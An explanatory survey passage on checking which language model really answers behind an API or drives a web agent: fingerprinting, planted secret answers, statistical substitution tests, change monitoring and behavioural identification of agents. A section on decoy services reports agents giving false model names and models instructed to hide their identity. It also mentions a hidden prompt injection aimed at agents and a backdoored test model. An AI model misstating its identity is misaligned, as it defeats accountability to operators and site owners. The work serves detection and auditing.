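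AdaptPrint then compares the service with each candidate model in three ways. First, it asks the candidates the same question and compares their answers with the service's. Second, it gives the candidates the beginning of the service's answer, asks them to continue, and compares the continuations with what the service wrote. Third, it asks the service and the candidates a follow-up question about that answer. The score for each comparison is half similarity of meaning and half overlap in wording. AdaptPrint picks the candidate with the highest total as the match.

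The second and third steps are meant to reduce the influence of the hidden system prompt. A long excerpt from the service's answer already reflects that prompt, so a candidate that continues it starts from a similar position. In a preliminary experiment with four models, each model generally assigned the highest probability to its own earlier answers, which suggests that answers can help identify the model that wrote them.

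The main trial tested 12 target models, each under 18 system prompts, against a list of 27 candidates. With one starting question, AdaptPrint ranked the right model first in 56% to 66% of cases. With three starting questions, which require six queries to the service, this rose to 80.6% (174 of 216 cases). The right model was among the top five 92.1% of the time. One target, Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5, accounted for many of the errors because its answers varied greatly in length, and AdaptPrint's measure of wording penalizes extra text.

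LLMmap ranked the right model first in only 36.6% of these cases, compared with its original 95.3%. The models were newer than in the original test, and many of the system prompts were much longer. The reference signatures also came from a single general prompt, whereas LLMmap's original training had covered many. When Li and colleagues built the references from a range of prompts and shortened the list to 12 candidates, LLMmap reached 57.4% and AdaptPrint 87.0%. A fingerprint's accuracy in a trial is therefore weak evidence of its accuracy on a service with different instructions.

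AdaptPrint also has an open version, which accepts the best match only if it leads the runner-up by a set margin. A larger margin rejects more unlisted models but also more correct matches. In a small test of two fine-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B under six sampling settings each, AdaptPrint ranked the original Llama model first in 8 of 12 cases. The researchers count this as success because they want to trace a model's origin, but for a customer who wanted the original, it would be a false acceptance.

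The 27 candidates were mostly small or inexpensive models, and none came from Anthropic, so the trial doesn't show how well the method separates the strongest current models. The method assumes that the same model answers every question, which isn't true if the service sends different questions to different models.

A more basic limit may be that answers contain only part of the information in the weights. In *Reading Between the Lines*, Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out that tests with direct access to the weights identify models almost perfectly, while tests of the output are less reliable. They attribute this to the many steps in a neural network that compress information before it reaches the answer. For a single simplified unit, they calculate that the change in output after a small change in input carries more than four times as much information about the unit's weight as the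 output itself. Their method, ZeroPrint, therefore replaces words in a question with near-synonyms and measures how the answer changes. It came second in AdaptPrint's main trial, with 48.1%.

### Secrets planted in training

An owner can also teach the model a distinctive answer instead of searching for one. Before release, the owner trains the model on a private list of questions with fixed, unlikely answers. To check a suspicious service later, the owner sends it some of these questions and looks for the planted answers. For example, the question "Who keeps the lamp at Orrin Point?" might have the planted answer "marzipan". If another model were equally likely to give any of 10,000 words, it would pass one question by chance once in 10,000 attempts, and two questions once in 100 million.

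Of all the ways to question a model, this is the most similar to a login with a shared secret, such as a printed list of one-time codes. The verifier and the model both have the answers, and an outsider who hasn't seen them can't work them out. But unlike a device with a private key, the model can't compute a new answer for every nonce and can only repeat the answers it learned.

The operator's harness can record each question and its answer. If the verifier asks the same question again, the harness can replay "marzipan" whichever model is running. The only defense is to use each pair once, so an owner with 40 pairs who uses four in each check can run ten checks. Sharing the list with customers would let them run the test themselves, but any of them could leak it.

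Optimized questions have the same weakness. Hu and colleagues found that an opponent who knew LLMPrint's prompts and word pairs could escape detection completely, while one who knew only the general method almost always failed. But the owner can replace used prompts even after releasing the model. Each new prompt takes about 0.2 hours to compute on one graphics processor for an 8-billion-parameter model. New planted pairs, by contrast, require more training, and copies already in circulation won't contain them. Hu and colleagues also note that planting a signal can make the model slightly worse.

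Even an unspent secret identifies only the model, so the marketplace's fraudster, who rents the genuine one, would still pass.

### An audit of resold models

Customers have good reason to test what they buy. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security in Germany, examined "shadow APIs". These services resell access to commercial models, often in countries where the developer doesn't offer it, without disclosing where they get it. The team searched the public code of papers from two 2024 AI conferences and found 92 projects that used language models through an API. Of these, 21 relied on at least one shadow API. The researchers then searched other code for the same web addresses and identified 17 services that appeared in 187 research papers. Individuals whose identities were unclear ran 15 of the 17.

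The risk for these customers is model substitution, in which a service supplies a different model from the one it names. The team chose three of the services, which they label A, E and H, and tested eight models on each, or 24 endpoints in all. They ran LLMmap with an updated list of models and obtained these nearest matches:

| Model sold | Service A | Service E | Service H |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o | Same | Qwen2.5-7B |
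| GPT-5 | GLM-4-9B | GLM-4-9B | Same |
| GPT-5-mini | Same, but distant | Same | GPT-5 |
| Gemini-2.0-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Gemini-2.5-flash | Same |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | Same, but distant | Same | Same |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | Same | Same | Same |
| DeepSeek-Chat | DeepSeek-V3-0324 | Same, but distant | Gemma-2-9B |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | DeepSeek-Chat | Same | DeepSeek-Chat |

Eleven endpoints (45.83%) matched a different model from the one being sold. Another three matched the right model, but at more than 1.25 times the distance measured for the official service.

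To measure the method's error rate, the researchers set up six endpoints, three honest and three with a substituted model. LLMmap wrongly flagged an honest endpoint in 3% of its decisions and missed a substitution in 5%. At a 3% false-alarm rate, 24 honest endpoints would produce less than one false alarm on average, so chance alone is a poor explanation for eleven alarms. But the substitutes in this test were already on LLMmap's list, and the real services may have used models or settings that were not. A second method, which compares two samples of answers statistically, also found differences at many of the same endpoints.

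The particular matches deserve less confidence than the overall finding because, as in the toy example, the nearest match can be the wrong model. Two of the eleven suggest that the seller replaced the advertised model with a more expensive one, GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4o and GPT-5-mini with GPT-5, which a dishonest seller would have little reason to do. The match between GPT-5 and GLM-4-9B is also doubtful, because GLM-4-9B is a small open model and the two endpoints that matched it scored only 2 to 8 percentage points below the official GPT-5 on a hard mathematics competition. A stronger model missing from the list, or GPT-5 under unusual settings, would explain those scores better.

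With Gemini-2.5-flash, all three services matched the right model, but they answered only about 37% of medical exam questions correctly, against 84% for the official service. Zhang and colleagues suspect that the services ran the real model with its step-by-step reasoning switched off or cut short to save money. If so, they were running the weights they claimed, but customers didn't get the performance they paid for.

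For these reasons, the researchers treat a match as evidence of which model is answering, not as proof. LLMmap estimates which known model is most similar, but it can't show whether a substitute is an older version, a compressed copy or a close imitation. A good enough imitation could pass both of their tests. The researchers also avoid inferring intent. They use "deceptive model claim" for any endpoint sold under one name whose fingerprint matches another, whatever the seller intended.

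A passing result is also provisional, because a service can change its model the next day. For researchers without official access, Zhang's team recommends testing an endpoint before using it and repeating a few of the questions daily or every few thousand requests.

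## How many questions does a reliable test need?

A customer who has paid for M can also check the claim without a fingerprint, by testing whether the service's answers come from the same distribution as M's. A model's distribution is the set of all answers it might give to a question, with the probability of each. A single answer is rarely enough to tell whether the distributions match, so the customer has to collect a sample.

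Statisticians treat this as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis is that the service answers with the claimed model's distribution. The verifier flags the service only if its answers would be improbable under that hypothesis. Two numbers describe how good the test is:

- The significance level, α, is the highest probability of flagging an honest service that the verifier is willing to accept, often 5%.
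- The power is the probability of flagging a service that does differ from M. If the power is 80%, the test misses the difference 20% of the time. That miss probability is called β.

In biometric terms, α limits the false reject rate and β is the false accept rate. A test's power depends on the difference it is trying to detect. The same test may have 100% power against another company's model and almost none against a lightly compressed copy of M. A pass therefore shows only that the test found no difference large enough for it to detect, which doesn't prove the null hypothesis.

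### Comparing two sets of answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, set out this approach for language models. The customer sends the same questions to the service and to a trusted copy of M, then calculates the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), a measure of the distance between two distributions:

MMD = E[k(r, r′)] + E[k(s, s′)] − 2 × E[k(r, s)]

Here r and r′ are two independent answers from the trusted copy, s and s′ are two from the service, and E is the average over all such pairs. The function k, called a kernel, scores how similar two answers to the same question are. The formula adds the average similarity among the trusted answers to the average similarity among the service's answers, then subtracts twice the average similarity between the two groups. If both groups come from the same distribution, all three averages are equal and the MMD is zero.

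With a limited sample, the estimate is rarely exactly zero even for an honest service. A permutation test shows how large it has to be before it counts as evidence:

1. The verifier calculates the MMD between the two samples.
2. The verifier pools all the answers, shuffles them, deals them into two groups of the original sizes and calculates the MMD again.
3. After many shuffles, the verifier counts how often the shuffled MMD was at least as large as the real one. This share is the p-value.
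4. If the p-value is below α, the verifier flags the service.

If the service is honest, its answers are interchangeable with the others, so the real grouping should look like any shuffled one.

Suppose the verifier asks each system four times to name a color. The trusted copy answers red three times and blue once, and the service answers blue three times and red once. Let k be 1 if two answers match and 0 if they don't. Within each group, 3 of the 6 pairs match, and between the groups, 6 of the 16 pairs match. The MMD is 0.5 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.375 = 0.25. There are 70 ways to assign the eight answers to the two systems, four each, and 34 of them give an MMD of 0.25 or more. The p-value is therefore 34/70, or about 0.49, so these answers are not evidence that the systems differ. With 20 answers from each system in the same proportions, the p-value falls to about 0.004.

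Longer answers almost never match exactly, so Gao and colleagues compared them position by position and counted the matching tokens. They used 25 questions, each asking the model to continue a passage from Wikipedia, and collected an average of ten answers per question, or 250 from each of the two models being compared. At a 5% significance level, the test had a median power of 77.4% against quantized copies and copies with a watermark (a statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written). It caught a 4-bit copy of Llama-3 8B 93% of the time, compared with 5% for a version of the test that counted only identical answers.

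Comparing each position separately can miss differences in how words are combined. A model that answers "red car" and "blue bus" equally often has the same word frequencies at each position as one that answers "red bus" and "blue car", so the MMD between them is zero. Results also varied for milder compression, with power against 8-bit copies ranging from 6% for Gemma-2 9B to 100% for two Llama models with 70 billion weights. In a harder version of the test, which compared characters instead of tokens, increasing the sample from 250 answers to 1,250 raised the power against an 8-bit copy of Llama-3 8B from 30% to 96%. The test detected full model replacements much more easily, missing only some swaps within the Llama family.

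*AgentProv* (2026) applies the same formula to an agent's choice of tools rather than to text, with the kernel k equal to 1 if the agent chose the same option twice for the same type of task.

In the summer of 2024, Gao's team tested 31 commercial endpoints for four Llama models and flagged 11, including every one from Perplexity. On coding tasks, Perplexity's version of Llama-3.1 8B gave correct code 6% of the time, compared with 67% for the weights that Meta had published. The test also flagged Fireworks' version on these tasks, even though its code was correct 68% of the time. A flag shows that an endpoint's answers differ from those of the published weights, but it doesn't show that they are worse or that the provider has replaced the model.

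### When only some answers come from a substitute

A service can also send just part of its traffic to a cheaper model. A simple calculation shows why this is harder to catch. Suppose for now that an honest answer never looks suspicious. The service sends a fraction q of its traffic to the substitute, and the verifier catches each substituted answer with probability d. One query then exposes the service with probability qd, and n independent queries all miss with probability (1 − qd)ⁿ. Setting this equal to β gives the number of queries needed:

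n = ln(β) ÷ ln(1 − qd)

With d = 0.3 and β = 0.05, the budgets are:

| Share of traffic substituted | Chance of exposure per query | Queries needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30% | 9 |
| 10% | 3% | 99 |
| 1% | 0.3% | 998 |

But honest answers sometimes look suspicious. If 1% of them do, an honest service has a 63% chance of producing at least one in 99 queries. The verifier therefore has to tolerate a few, which takes a larger sample. To catch 10% substitution while keeping false alarms and missed detections each near 5%, the verifier needs about 300 queries and flags the service if seven or more answers look suspicious. At 1% substitution, the verifier needs roughly 14,500 queries, because the share of suspicious answers increases only from 1% to 1.29%.

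*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (Zhang, Zhang and Qin, 2026) proves a general rule for how many queries a test needs when a substitute model answers a fraction q of them. The number grows in proportion to 1/q if the substitute often gives answers that the claimed model almost never would. If the two models' answers overlap too much for that, it grows in proportion to 1/q², so detecting a tenth as much substitution takes a hundred times as many queries.

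The MMD shrinks just as quickly, because it is a squared distance and a service that substitutes a fraction q of its answers moves only that fraction of the way from M to the substitute. At 20% substitution the MMD is therefore 4% of its value at full substitution, and at 10% it is 1%. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that with 20% of the answers substituted, the power of the MMD test fell to about the significance level, so it flagged the dishonest service hardly more often than an honest one.

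Cai and colleagues also trained classifiers to tell a model's answers from those of its quantized copies. Their accuracy was near 50%, no better than chance. This is compatible with the 93% that Gao's team reported for one 4-bit copy, since pooling hundreds of answers can reveal a difference too small to see in any one of them. But if a service mixes only a few answers from a quantized copy into its traffic, a text-only test has very little evidence of the substitution.

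### Better questions, fewer queries

Because the number of queries needed depends on the product of q and d, a verifier can make up for a low q by asking more revealing questions. Raising d from 0.3 to 0.9 reduces the number of queries needed to catch 10% substitution from 99 to 32, again assuming no false alarms.

*Trust from afar*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, measured how many queries it took to tell a trusted copy of GPT-2, a small model from 2019, from variants with further training, compression or a backdoor (a hidden behavior set off by a particular trigger). The number depended mainly on the choice of challenges and much less on the kind of modification. A responder that switched between models passed challenges made of repeated tokens, but a single mixed challenge exposed it. A backdoored model passed every ordinary set of challenges, but a single query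 designed around its trigger exposed it. That result is a best case, because a real verifier seldom knows the trigger. The exact counts may not carry over to today's far larger models, but the advantage of well-chosen questions probably does, since Kurian and colleagues also found it in their fingerprinting trial.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin's method, IRIS, asks for random numbers and strings. Models are poor at producing these and often have different habits when they try. IRIS works in two stages:

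1. Before contacting the suspect service, the verifier collects answers from a trusted source of M and from likely substitutes. A classifier learns which answers are unusual for M. The verifier measures how often M itself gives such answers (a) and how often each substitute does (d), and uses these rates to fix the number of queries.
2. The verifier then sends the service exactly that many queries and counts the unusual answers.

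The count also yields an estimate of the substituted share. If f is the fraction of unusual answers from the service, the estimate is:

q = (f − a) ÷ (d − a)

Suppose M gives an unusual answer 5% of the time and the substitute does so 55% of the time. If 20 of 80 answers from the service are unusual, then f is 25% and the estimated share is (0.25 − 0.05) ÷ (0.55 − 0.05), or 40%. If the verifier doesn't know the substitute, it can set d to 1, its highest possible value, to get a minimum share of (0.25 − 0.05) ÷ (1 − 0.05), or about 21%.

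The researchers tested IRIS on 17 models available through OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to many providers. They mixed answers from pairs of models in known proportions and sent 80 queries per audit:

| Share of answers substituted | Audits that raised a flag |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2% |
| 5% | 11% |
| 10% | 30% |
| 20% | 67% |
| 30% | 85% |
| 50% | 96% |

The estimated share was typically within about 4 percentage points of the true share. At 30% substitution, IRIS still flagged 78% of audits after the researchers removed the substitute from its library.

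These figures cover 218 of the 272 possible pairs. The researchers set the other 54 aside because the two models' answers were too similar or because the claimed model had no distinctive habits. Many of those pairs were close relatives, such as GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o-mini. A cheaper relative is an obvious model for a dishonest seller to substitute, so the table probably overstates how well the method would work in practice. The false-alarm rate averaged 1.7%, but it was 56% for one pair.

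IRIS was less good at planning the number of queries in advance than at detecting substitution. In one trial, Zhang, Zhang and Qin asked for 90% power against 30% substitution, and IRIS planned an average of 112 queries. The actual power averaged 73%, and only 17.8% of the usable pairs reached 90%. They attribute the shortfall to calibration, because they had only about 33 answers per pair to estimate the rates from.

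A reliable test can need far more answers from the trusted model than from the suspect. Suppose a verifier wants to send 99 queries and flag the service at the first suspicious answer, with at most a 5% risk of a false alarm. Honest answers must then look suspicious no more than about once in 2,000 times. To be 95% confident of that, the verifier would have to check about 5,900 trusted answers and find none suspicious.

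### Honest services with different settings

In practice, M's distribution depends on how a provider runs it. For example, the provider can change the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. If a model would say red 70% of the time and blue 30% at a temperature of 1, it will say red about 84% of the time at 0.5. The weights are the same, but a sensitive test will detect the change. Gao and colleagues' test flagged a change of temperature alone, from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5, in 97% to 100% of trials. Perplexity's answers were less varied than the reference model's, which is what a lower temperature would produce, but a lower temperature would hardly explain such poor results on the coding tasks.

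A provider's system prompt and the software that runs the model also change the answers. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) explain in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that a server processes several customers' requests together in a batch, and that the other requests slightly alter the probabilities the model calculates. Successive requests may also go to different processors. Even when Cai's team removed the random draw by having models always choose the most probable token, the outputs from different providers never matched exactly. IRIS could tell apart 14 of 15 pairs of providers that offered the same open model, which the researchers attributed to compression and low-level software. A verifier who treated every such difference as fraud would accuse most providers.

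These tests compare distributions. *DiFR* (2025) contrasts them with checks in which the verifier knows the random seed used to generate each answer. Those checks need the provider's help and belong with the methods for verifying the computation.

Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, deal with the problem by widening the null hypothesis. Under their version, a service is honest if it runs M with any of a range of legitimate settings. The test needs M's weights and only one answer to each question:

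1. The verifier runs M on each answer and looks up the probability that M gives to every token. Improbable tokens have a high "surprisal". The verifier adds up the surprisal of the whole answer, subtracts the total that M's own answers would have on average, and divides by the standard deviation. For example, if the expected total is 40, the standard deviation is 6 and the actual total is 61, the score is 3.5.
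2. The verifier looks for the temperature at which the scores of the whole batch average out to about zero. A provider's temperature setting shifts all the honest answers together, so this step cancels most of its effect.
3. The verifier counts the answers that still score above 3. Many of a substitute's answers remain unusual for M at any temperature.
4. The verifier compares this count with a threshold. To set it, the verifier simulates honest batches under 16 to 19 different settings and takes the strictest requirement among them. For 200 answers, the thresholds were between 5 and 8.

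The trial used 143,955 answers, collected from services offering two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B, and from likely substitutes. On 26 endpoints that the researchers classed as honest and ordinary, the false-alarm rate was never above 6.9%. They based this classification on the providers' documentation and a short test, so they could not rule out a hidden substitution. With 200 requests and 10% of the answers substituted, API-TAIL flagged the following shares of audits:

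| Claimed model | Substitute | Answers up to 30 tokens | Answers up to 400 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from another provider | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-27B, from the developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
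| Gemma-4-31B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

These rates are much better than those of older methods under the same conditions. Mei and colleagues also ran the MMD test and a rank test on the short answers. The rank test compares each answer from the service with 100 from a trusted copy and checks whether its rank among them looks random. After the researchers raised both tests' thresholds to tolerate the same legitimate settings, neither test ever detected the 10% substitution. The MMD test had only two answers per question in this comparison, but its detection rate was also 0% in a separate check on Qwen with ten answers per question.

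API-TAIL is poor at detecting answers substituted from the previous release of the same model. When Qwen3.6-27B was the substitute, served from its developer's platform and giving long answers, the test flagged only 7% of audits, even with 400 requests and a quarter of the answers substituted.

The test's tolerance also depends on which settings the verifier includes in the list. Some providers apply penalties that discourage a model from repeating itself. When the researchers left these out, the test flagged the Qwen developer's own endpoint in 27% of audits with short answers. One endpoint whose provider openly adds its own system prompt failed 79% of audits with short answers and 99% with long ones, even though the list included a default system prompt. Endpoints that compressed the weights to 4 bits nearly always passed on short answers, so a customer who paid for the full model would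 need a less tolerant test.

One audit costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes two to eight minutes on a graphics processor. But the audit works only for open models, because the verifier needs the weights. A customer of a closed model has to use a method like the MMD test or IRIS, with the developer's official service as the trusted source.

### How long a pass remains valid

The budget formula assumes that every query has the same chance of reaching the substitute. If a service switches to a smaller model only at busy times, q is zero at night, and a thousand queries at 3 a.m. will find nothing. Spreading the queries over days and hours helps detect this, but not an operator who recognizes the test and sends only those questions to the real M. *Trust from afar* concludes that no statistical test alone can rule out such switching, and proposes adding a cryptographic proof that ties each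 answer to fixed weights.

Services can also change without any intent to deceive. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, describe infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that degraded Claude's answers. At their peak, the bugs affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, and they went unnoticed for weeks. A test that the service had passed the month before would not have warned a customer about the degraded answers.

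Measuring how common such changes are requires a test that is cheap to repeat. The 2025 study by Chauvin's group sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and recorded the probabilities of the reply's first token. It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. At GPT-4.1 prices, these hourly checks cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the MMD test, and they detect much smaller changes. However, only 23% of the endpoints the group could reach on OpenRouter reveal these probabilities.

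The group's 2026 method needs only text. It looks for questions on which the model is almost evenly split between two first tokens, because a tiny change in the weights can then change which token it favors. If a model used to begin with "Yes" and "No" equally often, and it hasn't changed, it would begin ten answers in a row with the same word only about once in 500 tries. Eight of 53 endpoints changed within 23 days, and for one of them the provider had documented that it was redirecting requests to a different model.

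Both methods compare a service with its own past, so on their own they won't reveal a substitute that was already in use at the start. A customer can test the service thoroughly against M once and then use either method to watch for changes. An alarm doesn't show what caused the change, so it is a reason to repeat the full test.

Repeating the full test also produces more false alarms. In the API-TAIL trial, the highest false-alarm rate for an honest endpoint was 6.9% of audits. A customer who ran an independent audit of that endpoint every day would have about an 88% chance of at least one false alarm in a month. A customer who tests that often needs a stricter threshold, or at least a second failed audit before accusing the provider.

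## Can an agent be identified from what it does?

A customer who pays for a model can send it test questions, but a marketplace visited by an agent usually can't, because the agent takes its instructions from its user. The model's replies go to the harness, which turns them into clicks, keystrokes and web requests. The marketplace sees only these and any text the agent submits. LLMmap and the statistical tests don't work here because they need the model's answers to chosen questions.

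*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) calls this setting "blind and passive". The observer is blind because it sees only the effects of the model's output, and passive because it cannot question the model.

A website in this position can record ordinary visits and compare them with recordings of known agents. It can also design its service so that ordinary use requires input that helps identify the agent. For example, the marketplace might ask anyone who changes a delivery address to explain why in a few sentences. An agent has to write the explanation to finish its task, and the site can compare the wording with that of known models. Because the challenge is part of the task, the agent may not notice that it is being tested.

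### Recognizing a model by its clicks

Any website can log a visitor's actions with a short script. *Known By Their Actions* (Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such a log can identify the model behind a visit. Fourteen models each attempted 1,050 tasks on Wikipedia and Amazon, such as answering a question that requires several articles or finding a product that fits a description. All the models used the same harness, Midscene.js, which shows the model a screenshot and carries out the action it chooses. A script recorded every click, key press, scroll and page change, with its time in milliseconds.

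The researchers reduced each session to 41 numbers, including the average pause between clicks, the spread of click positions and the share of clicks that landed on links. They then trained XGBoost, a program that combines many small decision trees, on half of the tasks and tested it on another quarter.

Timing turned out to be the most useful information. Suppose one agent pauses for 4, 4 and 5 seconds between clicks and another for 2, 9 and 3 seconds. Both average between 4 and 5 seconds, but the standard deviation is about 0.5 seconds for the first agent and 3.1 for the second. Over a long session, differences like this can distinguish two models that click on the same things.

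The study reports its results as F1 scores, which combine two rates. Precision is the share of sessions attributed to a model that really came from it, and recall is the share of the model's sessions that the classifier attributed to it:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

F1 combines precision and recall, so a precision of 80% and a recall of 70% give an F1 of about 75%. Macro F1, the average over all 14 models, was between 73% and 79%, depending on the task set, compared with about 7% for random guessing. The headline figure of 96% is the score for one model, ByteDance's Seed-2.0-Lite, on one set of questions. The lowest score for any model was 45%.

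The classifier distinguished models by more than their ability. Claude Opus 4.6 answered 88% of the questions in one set correctly and was only moderately easy to recognize. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small model specialized in operating screens, answered under 3% correctly and was among the easiest to recognize.

Recognition also takes many recorded events. Macro F1 was 27% after ten events, 56% after 50 and 72% after 100, close to the 75% for complete sessions. An agent that signs in, changes an address and leaves might not produce enough events to identify its model.

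### When the task or the harness changes

Lugoloobi and colleagues also tested the classifier on sessions unlike those it was trained on. To compare harnesses, they used six of the models and a second harness, Browser Use, which gives the model the page's text as well as a screenshot.

| Training sessions | Test sessions | Models | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One task set | Same task set | 14 | 73–79% |
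| One task set | Other task set on the same site | 14 | 41–56% |
| Both task sets on a site | Either of them | 14 | 71–81% |
| One site | Other site | 14 | 26–30% |
| One harness | Same harness | 6 | 80–83% |
| One harness | Other harness | 6 | 10–21% |
| Both harnesses | Either of them | 6 | 74–81% |

Guessing among six models would be right about 17% of the time, so a classifier trained on one harness performed close to chance on the other. The harness determines what the model sees of the page and which actions it can choose from. The fingerprint is therefore specific to the combination of model and harness. A site that recognizes M in Midscene.js may not recognize M in the harness that the company's shopping assistant uses.

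The software that runs the model mattered less. When the researchers served three open models with a different program, a classifier trained on the first program still had a macro F1 of 83% to 84%. They did not vary the hardware or its location, which could also change the timings.

A site can partly solve these problems by recording more sessions, since training on both task sets or both harnesses restored most of the accuracy. But the site then needs labeled sessions for every combination it expects, and it can't control which harness a visitor uses.

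### Recognizing a product

The harness can reveal which agent is running. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) compared seven browsing agents: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's Atlas, Claude for Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Manus, Browser Use and Skyvern. Each agent ran about 1,000 sessions on a website built for the study, booking a flight, shopping or posting in a forum. Fifty-six students did the same tasks.

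All of the agents made the mouse pointer jump straight to each target instead of moving it across the page as a person does. The agents also entered text in distinctive ways. ChatGPT Agent pasted it with the Windows shortcut, Ctrl+V, even when its browser reported running on a Mac. Manus held each key down for about 53 milliseconds and Browser Use for about 10. Skyvern inserted most of a long text at once and typed only the last 20 characters. The researchers found the instruction for this in its source code.

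A classifier using only behavior distinguished the seven agents and the humans with an F1 of 99.9%. One using only technical browser attributes, such as screen size and installed fonts, reached 82%, because Atlas, Claude and Browser Use could look identical when they ran on the same computer.

Those behavioral scores come from tasks that the classifier had already seen. When the team left one of the three tasks out of training and tested on it, F1 fell to between 63% and 80%. Adding the browser attributes brought it back to between 93% and 97%. But those attributes partly describe the computers that ran the agents, and the team used the same computers for the training and test sessions. The scores would probably be lower for agents running on customers' own machines.

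FP-Agent identifies products. Much of what it detects, such as Skyvern's 20 characters, comes from the harness's code and would probably stay the same if the model changed. The trial didn't test whether the classifier would detect a change of model.

*Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) separated the harness from the model more carefully. The study ran three open-source harnesses, AutoGen, Browser Use and Skyvern, with the same model, GPT-5.4-mini, so any consistent difference among them must come from the harness or the computer it runs on. The other three agents, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, each used their own company's model, so for these the study identifies the harness and model together.

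Each agent made 30 visits to a set of test pages. On one page, a button appeared only when the pointer moved over a panel, and only AutoGen and Browser Use clicked it. On the last page on the list, the confirmation appeared a few seconds late. Four agents never tried that page, apparently because they plan the whole route in advance.

The classifier identified all six agents and the human visitors without error from behavior alone. But with only 30 visits per agent, the true error rate for any one of them could be as high as 9.5% (at 95% confidence). Technical traits of the connection were much less reliable. The Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT agents had nearly identical traits, and a classifier that used only these traits never identified Gemini correctly. The agents did differ in the order in which they offered encryption methods, but that order probably depends on the host computer's processor.

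Technical traits did better in a trial reported in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026). The researchers combined network data, request headers and browser attributes, and could tell six web agents from one another and from humans without analyzing behavior. Tools meant to disguise automation often made an agent easier to detect, because they can create combinations of attributes that no ordinary browser has.

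Recognizing an agent product would help the marketplace spot undeclared automation. In the FP-Agent trial, Cloudflare's free bot controls fully blocked only Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself. But anyone can download Skyvern or Browser Use and run it with a model of their choice, so recognizing the product doesn't reveal who is operating it or reliably identify the model.

### Making the task reveal the model

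*Say Shibboleth* takes its name from a biblical story in which guards identified enemies by how they pronounced a word. Pasquini, who also led the work on LLMmap, and colleagues built decoy services to identify AI agents that break into computer systems. The services hold something an attacker wants and require information from anyone who uses them, including the name of the model and ordinary workplace prose, such as a note explaining a planned change.

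The defender first checks the name the agent declares. If it is missing or is one that agents commonly borrow, the defender turns to the writing style. A program breaks the agent's text into sequences of two to five characters, gives more weight to the rarer ones, and matches the resulting profile to the nearest stored one, as LLMmap does with its signatures. Adding a new model requires only a few recorded runs.

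The trial covered 15 models in several harnesses, with seven kinds of attack task. On the two services that recorded both the names agents gave and their style, the combined method ranked the right model first in 90% to 92% of runs. Names alone identified the right model in 88% of runs on one service and 90% on the other. Style alone did so in 45% and 54%, compared with about 7% for guessing. The high overall accuracy therefore came mostly from agents that identified themselves truthfully.

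Agents did not consistently give their true model name. In 32% of runs, the agent gave at least one false name, and in 25% it gave both a false name and the true one. Most false names were placeholders or retired models, and 13 of the 15 models gave the name of an old version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet at least once. One agent running Grok 4.6 sent 69 different names in 123 attempts and gave the right one only once. The first name an agent gave was correct in 76% of runs. Ignoring names that agents often gave falsely raised this to 89%.

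Writing style seems to carry over to a new harness better than clicks do, though the comparison is rough because the two trials used different models and tasks. When the researchers left a whole harness out of training, accuracy from style alone fell by only 3 or 4 percentage points. A harness restricts how an agent can click but usually passes on the model's sentences unchanged, which may explain the difference. For a kind of task that the program hadn't seen, accuracy from style fell by 9 points on one service and stayed the same on the other.

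The researchers then told six models never to reveal their identity and to give a particular false name if asked. The models used the false name in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of declared names fell from 95% to 8%. The accuracy of identification from style fell only from 81% to 77%. Both figures are higher than in the main trial, but they cover fewer models and only one task. The instruction concerned only the name, so the result doesn't show what would happen if an agent also tried to change how it writes.

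This also exposed a weakness in the combined method, which accepts any plausible name, so its accuracy dropped to 8% as well. The team's fix accepts a name only if that model's style is on file, and otherwise identifies the agent by style. This raised accuracy to 79%, but all the false names in the trial belonged to models not on file. The fix would not help against an agent that uses the name of a model on file.

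In a comparison with five models, agents gave their true name in 14 of 15 runs when the service required it as part of the job, but in none of 30 runs when text hidden in the service told them to identify themselves. The agents recognized the hidden text as an attempt to manipulate them, and many concluded that the server was a decoy.

The trial provides less evidence about the strongest closed models, many of which refuse to attack computer systems. The team could include Claude Opus 5 only through a special access program for security work.

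### Identifying the harness

Pasquini and colleagues found that writing style did little to identify harnesses, and looked instead at how the software handles routine work. Some harnesses mask passwords in a tool's output before the model reads it. Harnesses also differ in how long they let a command run and whether they carry out several actions at once. A server can often infer these behaviors from the agent's later requests.

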